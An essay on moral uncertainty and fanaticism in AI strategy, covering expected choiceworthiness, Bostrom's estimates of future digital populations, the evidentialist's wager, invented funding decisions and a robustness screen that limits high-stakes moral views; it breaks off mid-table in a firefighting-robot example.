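# Robustness requirements as a protection against fanatical moral views about AI

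## Expected value, moral uncertainty and fanaticism

People who fund, build or regulate artificial intelligence make choices that may have very far-reaching effects, without knowing for sure what matters morally. On some moral views the stakes are astronomical. If digital minds can have lives that count, for instance, an AI policy might affect populations far larger than any so far. The chance that one policy makes such a difference may be tiny, and a careful person may have little confidence in the moral view. But the standard methods for deciding under uncertainty multiply stakes by probability, so large enough stakes outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism. One proposed protection is a robustness requirement, under which an intervention must look acceptable on many moral views.

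### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024), an agent can have $49 for sure or toss a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss has an expected value of (1/2 × $100) + (1/2 × $0) = $50, so an agent who cares only about expected dollars takes it, despite a 50% chance of getting nothing.

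The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson to explain why we should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability instead of picking the option most likely to turn out best. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C have an expected value of 0 each. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best, because a mistake with B or C would be much worse than the small benefit she gives up.

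### Credence in moral views

Jill's doubts are about drugs, but a person can also know all the relevant facts and still not know what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do but is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

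MacAskill and his co-authors represent a morally uncertain person by her credences in different moral views, which are her degrees of confidence in them from 0 to 1. A moral view can be a complete theory of what matters morally or a single disputed claim, such as the claim that killing is no worse than letting die. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given view. Some views only rank options, but many also give rough quantities, so that one option can be slightly more choiceworthy than a second and far more choiceworthy than a third.

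Their rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, applies Jill's calculation about drugs to moral views. An agent multiplies the choiceworthiness each view assigns to an option by her credence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. In Baker's example, an agent could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. She has one third of her credence in Kantian deontology, on which lying breaches a serious duty, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare.

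| Option | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The expected values in the last column are (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4 for telling the truth and (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32 for lying. So she should tell the truth, even though she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she ought to lie.

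Baker chose the numbers purely for illustration. Truth-telling is ahead by 110 on the Kantian view and behind by 1 on the utilitarian view, so it has the higher expected value whenever credence in the Kantian view is above 1 in 111, a little under 1%. If the −100 were −1,000,000, a credence of about one in a million would be enough.

MacAskill and his co-authors defend the rule by arguing that the kind of uncertainty should make no difference. Sophie, for example, is wondering whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it was before she could know how to decide. It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even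 if moral truths, unlike the results of coin tosses, are necessary. The thousandth digit of π is also necessary, and someone who has never worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

### The common scale

Adding across the rows of Baker's table makes sense only if a Kantian point and a utilitarian point are amounts of the same thing, which is a substantial assumption. A view's ranking of gambles fixes the ratios between differences in value. For example, if a guarantee of B is as good as an even chance of A or C, then B's value lies halfway between theirs. But the ranking does not fix the size of the unit, just as the ratios between temperature differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is therefore hard to see what could make breaking a promise on one theory three times as serious as losing some welfare on another, and some philosophers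 conclude that such comparisons are always, or almost always, meaningless.

Another sceptical argument takes cases where a comparison does look natural and objects to its consequences. MacAskill and his co-authors quote an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the present average is one unit, total happiness rises by 6 billion units and average happiness falls by half a unit. If both changes are measured on one scale, the policy has positive expected value unless credence in the view that only the total matters is below roughly one in 12 billion, a result Hedden finds crazy.

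MacAskill and colleagues reply that people often compare across moral views successfully. Two utilitarians might agree about everything concerning humans but disagree about whether animals count. Surely saving a human life matters equally on both views, and that is enough to align the two scales. MacAskill and colleagues favour explaining such comparisons with a universal scale, a single measure of choiceworthiness that belongs to no particular theory and can be applied to many. Baker grants them this for the sake of argument. The common scale makes it possible for one view to outweigh all the others combined.

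### Fanaticism

In the technical sense, a choice is fanatical because of how the person making it trades probability against value. That person may be tolerant, full of doubt, and almost sure that the choice will achieve nothing. She is then close to the opposite of a fanatic in the ordinary sense, who is too certain and too impatient with those who disagree.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism by comparing a safe bet, which yields some modest value *v* with certainty, with a long shot, which yields a much larger value *V* with probability ε and otherwise nothing. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite *v*, there is some finite *V* large enough to make the long shot better.

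The thesis implies that for any given probability ε of winning, and any given value *v* that one would have to give up, some prize is big enough to justify the gamble. It does not imply that a particular prize, such as a galaxy full of happy people, is big enough for any particular gamble. For anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit, any prize with a value *V* greater than *v* divided by ε is big enough.

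Wilkinson's main example compares donating $2,000 to two charities. The first will certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the hope that blissful minds could run on it in the far future. Suppose the donation has a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the research succeed. If success would create more than 10^100 blissful lives, each worth as much as the life saved, donating to the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, but he admits that he finds choosing the research counterintuitive.

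The thesis applies however large the value *v* of the safe bet is, provided it is finite. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a guaranteed Utopia, which on this thesis is worse than a gamble with a minuscule chance of a sufficiently superior "Mega Utopia" and otherwise nothing.

Wilkinson's definition concerns which option is better and covers only gains. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) instead asks how much one should be willing to give up, and includes losses. The fanatical answer is that one should give up any finite amount of value for a tiny probability of a gain, or to avoid a tiny probability of a loss, as long as the gain or loss is large enough. Including losses is important for AI because much of the argument there is about preventing disasters. Many people who would dismiss the positronium charity are much less sure about dismissing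 a small risk of something terrible.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue named after a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with many times its contents. Pascal declines. He might give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but he finds a promise of 2,000 times the money much less credible, so the higher offer doesn't persuade him.

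The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the probability that he has them, and would use them to keep any promise at all, at one in 10 quadrillion. This may be his mistake, and it is the step that loses him his wallet, because the probability stays the same however large the promise. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth about one happy day to him, so an offer of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet, giving up one happy day for an expected gain of 100. Everything in the offer is finite, so the problem doesn't depend on the mathematics of infinity.

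A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, removes the magic. The mugger instead appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the very slight chance that an everyday action affects it.

### How the rule for moral uncertainty inherits the problem

A moral view can raise the same problem as the mugger. Baker imagines a theory on which the stakes of some decision, or of nearly all decisions, are extremely high. If they are high enough compared with the stakes on every other view, an agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness must act as that theory directs, even when her credence in it is very low. This can happen even if she is certain of the facts. If she is uncertain about them too, the probabilities multiply. A credence of one in a thousand in the view, combined with a one in a million chance that the act makes a difference, leaves one chance in a billion, which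 large enough stakes will still outweigh.

The theory need not be outlandish, either. MacAskill and his co-authors consider someone undecided between total utilitarianism, which counts all future people, and a version that counts only people who already exist. They put the number of people alive at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. If the stakes are even 1,500 times higher on total utilitarianism, a credence of less than a tenth of 1% in it is enough to determine which option has the higher expected value.

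They do not think this counts against comparing the views. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility rightly dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would have responded by treating the destruction of the planet as less bad than it seemed. They argue that a view on which more is at stake should likewise get more weight.

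I find it hard to fault the analogy, but it leaves open what to do when the probability is far smaller than Teller's seemed and we have no calculation to settle the question.

MacAskill and his co-authors concede that a rule is worrying if it demands actions with almost no chance of doing any good. They mainly respond that this problem affects decision theory as a whole, and that whatever best solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts that the solutions carry over so easily.

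Giving the troublesome view a credence of zero is hard to justify if thoughtful people hold it, because the agent would have to be certain that no evidence could ever raise that credence. Infinite stakes make the problem worse. If an agent has some credence in a view on which an option is infinitely right, and some in a view on which it is infinitely wrong, the option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule gives no guidance. But vast finite stakes are enough to produce fanaticism.

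### Value and utility

Everything so far has assumed that an agent should treat twice the value as twice as important when she gambles. Orthodox decision theory requires only that she maximize expected utility. Utility rises with value, which measures how good an outcome is, but need not rise in proportion to it, because utility also reflects her attitude to risk.

Baker's coin toss shows the difference. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars she receives. The sure $49 then has a utility of 7, while the toss has an expected utility of (1/2 × 10) + (1/2 × 0) = 5, so she takes the $49. She still agrees that $100 is better than $49, but she isn't willing to risk as much for it.

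This kind of caution does not by itself prevent fanaticism. With square-root utility, a long shot at value *V* with probability ε still beats a safe bet worth *v* once *V* exceeds *v* divided by ε squared. Bostrom's mugger would have to promise a little over 10^32 happy days instead of just over 10^16, but he can promise any number. To be safe from him, Pascal would need a utility function with an upper limit, so that past some point even an enormous increase in value adds almost no utility.

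### The robustness screen

A robustness screen rejects any option that at least one admitted moral view ranks below a stated baseline. It does not add up choiceworthiness across views, so astronomical stakes give a view no extra weight. Does this screen stop fanatical views from deciding AI strategy? Would it be better to use bounded utility, which sets upper and lower limits on the value of any outcome, or discounting, which ignores sufficiently small probabilities?

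## Views about AI that combine small probabilities with vast stakes

Critics often complain that arguments for work on AI depend on tiny probabilities. This complaint is hard to assess without knowing which probability is tiny. The small number could be a person's credence in the moral view on which the stakes are vast, the probability of a state of the world such as a future with huge digital populations, or the difference that one action makes to the probability of an outcome.

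Two of Tarsney's examples distinguish how likely a catastrophe is from how likely an action is to prevent it. Asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide hit Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is below one in a million. But if one were on its way, a working deflection system might well save everyone. By contrast, the risk of nuclear war over a century may be substantial, but a young person who becomes a diplomat to help prevent one changes that risk very little.

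An agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness can ignore this distinction because she multiplies all the factors together, but someone who wants to disregard small probabilities can't. Suppose the diplomat lowers the chance of war from 20% to 19.99999%. The change is tiny, but war and peace both remain quite likely, so a policy of disregarding improbable outcomes gives her no reason to disregard either.

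### How large the digital future could be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10^13 stars and that an advanced civilization could use each one to power 10^42 computer operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate that excludes digital minds and assumes 10^10 biological humans around each star. On that estimate, each second of delay still forgoes more than ten trillion lives.

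Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gave totals for the whole of the future.

| Who lives in the future | Main assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 1 billion people at a time for 1 billion years | 10^16 lives |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | One star in 1,000 has a planet that supports 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 lives |
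| Digital minds across the accessible universe | The same computing power per star and per mind as in 2003, with stars lasting 5 billion years on average | 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives |

The digital total follows from the biological total above it. Under those assumptions, 10^34 years of biological life requires roughly 10^19 stars. If each star runs 10^25 minds for 5 billion years, the result is close to 10^54 years of experience. Bostrom offers these totals as lower bounds on what a technologically mature civilization could support, not as a prediction that anyone will build one.

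Bostrom then multiplies these estimates of future lives by small reductions in existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. With 10^16 lives at stake, a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth 10^8 lives. For the digital total, he supposes only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct and a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. The product is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. (Bostrom gives 10^20, which is too low.) The 1% is a probability about the state of the world and isn't tiny. Nearly all of the smallness comes from the 10^-20, the amount by which the action reduces the risk.

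### Safety and speed

Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should choose safety over speed when the two conflict, even though delaying technological development loses 10^29 potential lives per second. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. On his figures, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

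His answer was less definite for a person-affecting view, which holds that people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist, and that there is no general reason to create extra lives. People alive today would benefit from settling the supercluster only if they lived long enough to see it, perhaps because of advances in medicine. Speed would then have to be balanced against safety.

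The argument for safety does not apply to actions that leave existential risk unchanged. If such an action brings settlement forward by one second, then on the total view it is worth 10^29 lives, enough to outweigh almost any ordinary downside.

### Which moral views have vast stakes

Bostrom's reasoning depends on value adding up across people, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call this kind of reasoning an argument from astronomical scale, and use an example to show how average utilitarians can reject it. In the example, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone's welfare to 2. Another leaves them as they are and creates new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarians prefer the second option if it creates enough people, but average utilitarians always prefer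 the first, because the second would leave average welfare below 1.5.

Even someone with low credence in an additive view may need to worry about vast populations. Tarsney and Thomas argue that average and additive views differ less than the example suggests, because it leaves out everyone whom the choice doesn't affect, such as people and animals in the past. Adding a few people to a very large existing population changes the average by an amount roughly proportional to the number added. Average utilitarians should then count each new life by how far its welfare is above or below the existing average, which is an additive calculation.

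This makes large populations matter on more views than one would expect, but only if the population that the choice doesn't affect is large compared with the one it does. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population is at least much larger than the present and near-future human population. For a choice that affects 10^40 or 10^52 digital lives, it would have to be vastly larger still.

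### Forecasts about digital minds

The largest totals also require that digital minds be possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one, with 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

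Respondents also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimate how fast the number of digital minds would then grow. The median answer was that within five years digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin relay two reasons for expecting rapid growth. Digital minds could reproduce explosively, and electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that one mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours.

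Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Consistent with this, the median probability given to digital minds being created by 2040 was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers and 15% among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. But Caviola and Saad also cite a larger and more representative survey, in which the median date for a 50% chance that digital minds exist was 2050 among both AI researchers and the US public.

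Even the forecasters' 15% is far above a Pascalian probability. Someone who thinks the topic depends on a remote possibility would have to disagree with nearly everyone in the survey. But a billion human equivalents is only 10^9, while Bostrom's total is 10^52, and a forecast about the first few years is very weak evidence about whether digital minds will ever spread across the accessible universe.

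The respondents also disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Some thought developers would design these minds to flourish, while others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. If the pessimists are right, a vast digital population would be a vast harm, and a view on which digital lives count would give equally strong reasons to prevent it.

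### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's reply

Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's exaggerate the value of reducing risk. One of his objections concerns the period over which the risk is reduced. To produce 10^16 lives on Earth, humanity has to survive for a billion years, or 10 million centuries. To have a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, it would need an average extinction risk of no more than about 2 in a million per century. Even a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point, if it refers to the risk over the whole billion years, may therefore require people to make every century extraordinarily safe, while a grant made today mostly affects the current century.

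The same problem arises if a grant reduces only this century's risk, because later risks remain. If each later century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries if it survives this one. With a billion lives per century, that makes 10^11 future lives instead of 10^16. At a 10% risk per century, humanity can expect to last only about 10 more centuries. People who think the risk will always be high therefore have less reason to value surviving this century, at least as far as future lives are concerned. Future populations may also be smaller than the available resources would allow.

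Tarsney accepts in reply that the simple models behind the huge totals are probably wrong, but argues that the possibility that they are right is enough to keep the expected number of lives very large. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", after which wiser institutions and settlements on other planets will make extinction very unlikely. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below 0.1%. Suppose someone gives 99.9% to Thorstad's kind of future, with 10^11 lives, and 0.1% to one with 10^16. The expected number of lives is then about 10^13, a hundred times what it would be if the smaller future were certain. Even a one in a billion billion chance of 10^52 lives adds 10^34 to the expected number.

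Uncertainty over orders of magnitude raises the expected number of lives at stake. If a person's best guess is 10^16 lives but she thinks 10^15 and 10^17 equally likely, the average of those two figures is just over 5 × 10^16, about five times her best guess. The average is higher because a figure ten times her guess adds far more than a figure one-tenth of it takes away.

The arithmetic is correct, but it answers Thorstad only if one already accepts expected value. As Tarsney acknowledges, the reply relies on the fanaticism that critics object to. Bostrom's argument needed one action to make a small difference, whereas the reply may also involve a very low probability that the world is one in which the action leads to a vast future.

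This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a calculation on which all the mass and energy in the accessible universe would allow up to 10^121 computations if saved until the universe had cooled. That is more than 10^40 times the number of computations behind his estimate of 10^52 digital lives. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and gives the larger figure a credence of one in 10^40 should let it outweigh that estimate. Her expected value then depends mostly on the most extreme hypothesis she hasn't ruled out, which is also the one she knows least about.

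### Acausal effects

Unlike the earlier arguments, where the stakes come from what an action might cause, acausal arguments derive the stakes from what a choice indicates about the choices of other agents, including agents too far away to influence.

These arguments depend on a dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, which usually lead to the same choice. According to causal decision theory, an agent should do what is likely to cause the best results. According to evidential decision theory, she should do what gives her the best evidence of good results, so she weighs each possible outcome of an option by its probability given that she takes that option.

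*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes a case in which evidential and causal decision theory differ. A person can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A certainly contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected her to take only box B, and is empty if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and is right 99% of the time.

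On causal decision theory, she should take both boxes, because her choice can't change what is in box B and taking box A as well saves one more life. On evidential decision theory, she should take only box B, because this saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, while taking both saves an expected (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 11) = 1.1. The evidential stakes are thus 8.8 lives and the causal stakes are 1.

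Now suppose she has only 1% credence in evidential decision theory and weights the stakes by her credences. Taking only box B has a weighted advantage of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 under evidential decision theory, and taking both has a weighted advantage of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 under causal decision theory, so she should take both.

The wager adds other people to the case. If many agents elsewhere reason similarly and face similar choices, her taking one box is evidence that they will too. This raises the evidential stakes and leaves the causal stakes at one life. The evidential stakes must exceed 99 lives to outweigh the causal stakes, since 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. Her own boxes supply 8.8 lives, which leaves 90.2. If her choice raises the probability that each of the others takes one box by one percentage point, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, so 1,025 of them make up the difference.

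MacAskill and colleagues use Bostrom's population totals to argue that assuming this many correlated agents is conservative. They conclude that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should typically act on evidential decision theory, even if she thinks it is probably false.

Someone who accepts maximizing expected choiceworthiness can treat each combination of a decision theory and a theory of value as a separate moral view, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest in a footnote. Finding a common scale is also easier here than it was for Kantians and utilitarians, because the two decision theories differ only over which probabilities to use and can share the same measure of value.

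### Objections to the wager

MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which a correlated agent lowers the evidential stakes of a choice. They offer it in reply to the suspicion that a shared measure of value rigs the comparison, since correlated agents seem only to raise those stakes. In the case, a person chooses between boxes of money for charity. Her evil twin makes a perfectly correlated choice with half the sums and gives his money to an organization that undoes the charity's work. The evidential stakes would be $9,600 without the twin but fall to $4,800 with him, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000. Such cases are possible, but MacAskill and colleagues think they are rare.

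There might also be distant agents who tend to do the opposite. If they outnumbered the similar agents, evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes, though the evidential stakes could still be larger. The effects would cancel only if the two groups were almost exactly balanced, which MacAskill and colleagues consider an unlikely coincidence. The objection mainly makes it less certain which action the wager supports.

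The more serious difficulty is whether to weigh stakes across decision theories at all. MacAskill and colleagues defend doing so by appealing to intuitions about cases. If box B might contain a million doses and box A contains only a stick of gum, it seems right to leave the gum. If box A certainly contains a million doses and, on the evidential theory, the only reward for leaving it is a stick of gum, it seems right to take both boxes. People seem to respond to how much is at stake on each theory. But someone who is unsure between the two theories should presumably also be unsure whether to weigh them this way. One alternative is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. Uncertainty about whether to do that or to weigh the stakes requires a further theory, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this regress is a major challenge and simply assume that it has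 a solution.

The original wager does not rely on a tiny probability. Its 1% credence in evidential decision theory is low but not negligible, and the correlated agents may well exist. The shift in each agent's behaviour is small, but there are many agents, so on the evidential view the total gain is substantial and quite likely to occur. The wager can become fanatical when there are more agents, because the credence it requires falls as their number rises. With 10^16 agents, each as weakly correlated as before, a credence of about 10^-15 in evidential decision theory would be enough.

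If the universe is infinite and every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs endlessly, a person has infinitely many copies facing the same choice. Any credence above zero in evidential decision theory might then be enough for it to determine what the person should do. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares options by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent. As the region grows, the evidential stakes grow without limit, but the causal stakes do not. The rule has problems, including a conflict with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

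### Five invented decisions

The five decisions below and all their numbers are invented. We assume that the agent can measure choiceworthiness in lives saved on every view, and that the 20 lives in the alternatives count equally on every view.

1. Ordinary grant. A funder can pay for AI safety work that lowers the risk of human extinction by 10^-8, from 5% to 4.999999%. The funder counts only the 8 billion people now alive. The same money could instead save 20 lives for certain.

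2. Digital-population grant. There is a 1% chance that 10^40 happy digital lives will exist whatever the funder does. A grant would raise that chance by 10^-15. The funder has a credence of 10% that digital lives count morally. The alternative again saves 20 lives.

3. Acausal policy. An AI company can adopt a policy that saves 19 lives or one that saves 20. On a view in which its directors have a credence of 0.1%, choosing the first policy is also worth a further 10^20 lives, because it indicates that distant agents will act in the same cooperative way.

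4. Prohibition. The funder is again considering the ordinary grant, but now has a credence of 10^-6 in a view on which making it would be a wrong as bad as 10^50 deaths. The only alternative is to do nothing.

5. Rushed launch. A company can release an AI system early or wait. On a view in which its directors have a credence of 5%, an early release gains 10^30 lives by speeding up the settlement of space. On their other views it costs 100 lives. It leaves the risk of extinction unchanged.

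The figure of 10^30 lives in the rushed launch example is not entirely arbitrary. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^29 potential lives, so the total view counts settling it ten seconds sooner as a gain of 10^30 lives.

The expected choiceworthiness of the ordinary grant is 10^-8 × 8 billion = 80 lives, against 20 for the alternative. For the digital-population grant, it is 0.1 × 10^-15 × 10^40 = 10^24 lives.

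| Decision | Expected choiceworthiness in lives | Choice | Choice if the high-stakes view had no weight | Credence in that view below which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Grant 80, alternative 20 | Make the grant | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Digital-population grant | Grant 10^24, alternative 20 | Make the grant | Save 20 lives | 2 × 10^-24 |
| Acausal policy | First policy about 10^17, second policy 20 | Save 19 lives | Save 20 lives | 10^-20 |
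| Prohibition | Grant about −10^44, nothing 0 | Do nothing | Make the grant | 8 × 10^-49 |
| Rushed launch | Launch about 5 × 10^28, wait 0 | Launch early | Wait | 10^-28 |

In every case except the ordinary grant, a single view with vast stakes reverses the choice the agent would otherwise make, and her credence in that view hardly matters. In the rushed launch, for example, the directors would still have to launch if their credence fell from 5% to one in a billion billion.

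In the ordinary grant, only the difference the action makes is tiny. A 5% risk of extinction is not remote, and the grant doesn't rely on an unusual moral view. Whether real grants reduce the risk by as much as 10^-8 is a separate question. The digital-population grant also depends on a tiny difference, 10^-15, but the 1% chance of the digital future and the 10% credence that it matters are both fairly ordinary.

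In the prohibition case, the only small probability is the funder's one-in-a-million credence in the view, because making the grant is certain to be wrong if the view is correct. The acausal policy also depends on credence alone, but people often take a probability of 0.1% seriously, for instance when deciding whether to have surgery.

The rushed launch does not involve a tiny probability. A person could reject fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense, refuse every gamble with a chance of success below one in a million, and still find that a view she thinks is 95% likely to be false requires her to sacrifice 100 lives. In this case, she objects to one view outweighing all the others.

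Better estimates would not help much, because none of the choices in the table would change even if every one of the vast figures were too high by a factor of a trillion. A rival moral view could easily change them, though. Suppose the funder in the prohibition case comes across a view on which withholding the grant is as bad as 10^54 deaths, and gives it a credence of one in a billion. Withholding the grant is then as bad in expectation as 10^45 deaths, while making it is as bad as 10^44, so the funder should make the grant after all.

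## How a robustness screen limits the influence of high-stakes views

### Cluster thinking

Charity evaluators faced a version of this problem before it came up for AI. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky contrasts two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds a single model, enters her best guess for each question in it, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against each other. She gives more weight to perspectives that she would be unlikely to revise if she learned more.

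In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children and Charity B does research that might help people settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then adjusts for her doubts. She halves the estimate for A twice. She cuts the estimate for B by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, because the calculation is speculative, the organization may be weak, experts prefer A, and charities like A have a better track record. Together, these cuts divide B's estimate by 8,000 and A's by 4, so B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, as it easily could be with populations as large as Bostrom's.

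A cluster thinker considers the same facts but limits how much the speculative estimate can affect the conclusion, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing". A very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

Karnofsky's main reason is that extreme results often come from mistakes. If one part of a forecasting system disagreed with the rest by a factor of 10^10, its builders would suspect a coding error. He also imagines a drunk person whose reasoning suggests that jumping from a height has high expected value, and argues that she should distrust this conclusion however high the value is.

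This reason is less convincing for moral views. Under total utilitarianism, the stakes are vast because the view counts everyone and the future may contain a great many people, not because of an arithmetic mistake. A defence of limiting the influence of moral views has to work even if the large numbers are correct.

### The steps of the screen

A robustness screen is stricter than cluster thinking. Karnofsky weighs perspectives and gives none of them a veto, whereas one objection is enough for the screen to reject an option. A person applies it in five steps:

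1. List the moral views in which she has some credence.
2. Set an admission threshold, the least credence a view needs to count. The examples below use 1%.
3. Fix a baseline, such as doing nothing or continuing with current policy.
4. For each admitted view, record whether the option is better than the baseline, equally good or worse.
5. Reject the option if it is worse on any admitted view. Otherwise, let it through.

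The choice of baseline can change the result. The funder considering the digital-population grant has 90% credence in views on which digital lives don't count. On those views the grant achieves nothing, which is worse than saving 20 lives but no worse than doing nothing. So the screen rejects the grant if the baseline is saving the 20 lives, but those views are no reason to reject it if the baseline is doing nothing.

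Some moral views don't rank every pair of options. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a rule on which one option beats another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness however one fills in the missing comparisons. Suppose someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which there is no fact about how benefits to different people compare. The rule can't rank saving 100 lives above sparing someone else a headache, because she could fill in the missing comparison with any numbers. The screen avoids this problem even without an admission threshold, because it rejects an option only if the option is worse on some view, and an option isn't worse on a view on which the two options can't be compared.

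The screen also doesn't rank the options that pass. In the acausal policy example, saving 19 lives and saving 20 are both better than doing nothing, so both would pass with that baseline. If the directors then chose between them by expected choiceworthiness, their 0.1% credence in the high-stakes view would again lead them to save 19. To prevent stakes from affecting the decision at all, they would need a second rule that also ignores stakes.

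### Worst-case and majority rules

The screen resembles the worst-case rule, or maximin, which picks the option whose lowest choiceworthiness on any view is highest. But maximin compares amounts of choiceworthiness across views, while the screen compares an option with the baseline on one view at a time.

In the case of the rushed launch, suppose waiting is worth 0 on every view, while launching is worth −100 on most of the directors' views and 10^30 on the high-stakes view. The lowest value is −100 for launching and 0 for waiting, so the worst-case rule selects waiting. But the directors could just as well describe the gain from launching as a loss from waiting, so that on the high-stakes view launching is worth 0 and waiting −10^30. The differences between the options stay the same, yet the worst-case rule now selects launching, because −100 is better than −10^30. This change affects neither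 the screen nor which option has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

A majority rule would let an option through if it is at least as good as the baseline on views that together have more than half of the credence. It would reject the rushed launch by 95% to 5%.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) prove which of several rules are fanatical in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They are mainly interested in AI systems that act for a society whose members disagree about ethics, so they use credence to represent how widely the society accepts a view. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to help in only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a form of deontology that gives it an absolute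 duty to save a person it finds in immediate danger.

| Option | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Lowest value | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −10,000 | −1 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −1,000 | −2 |

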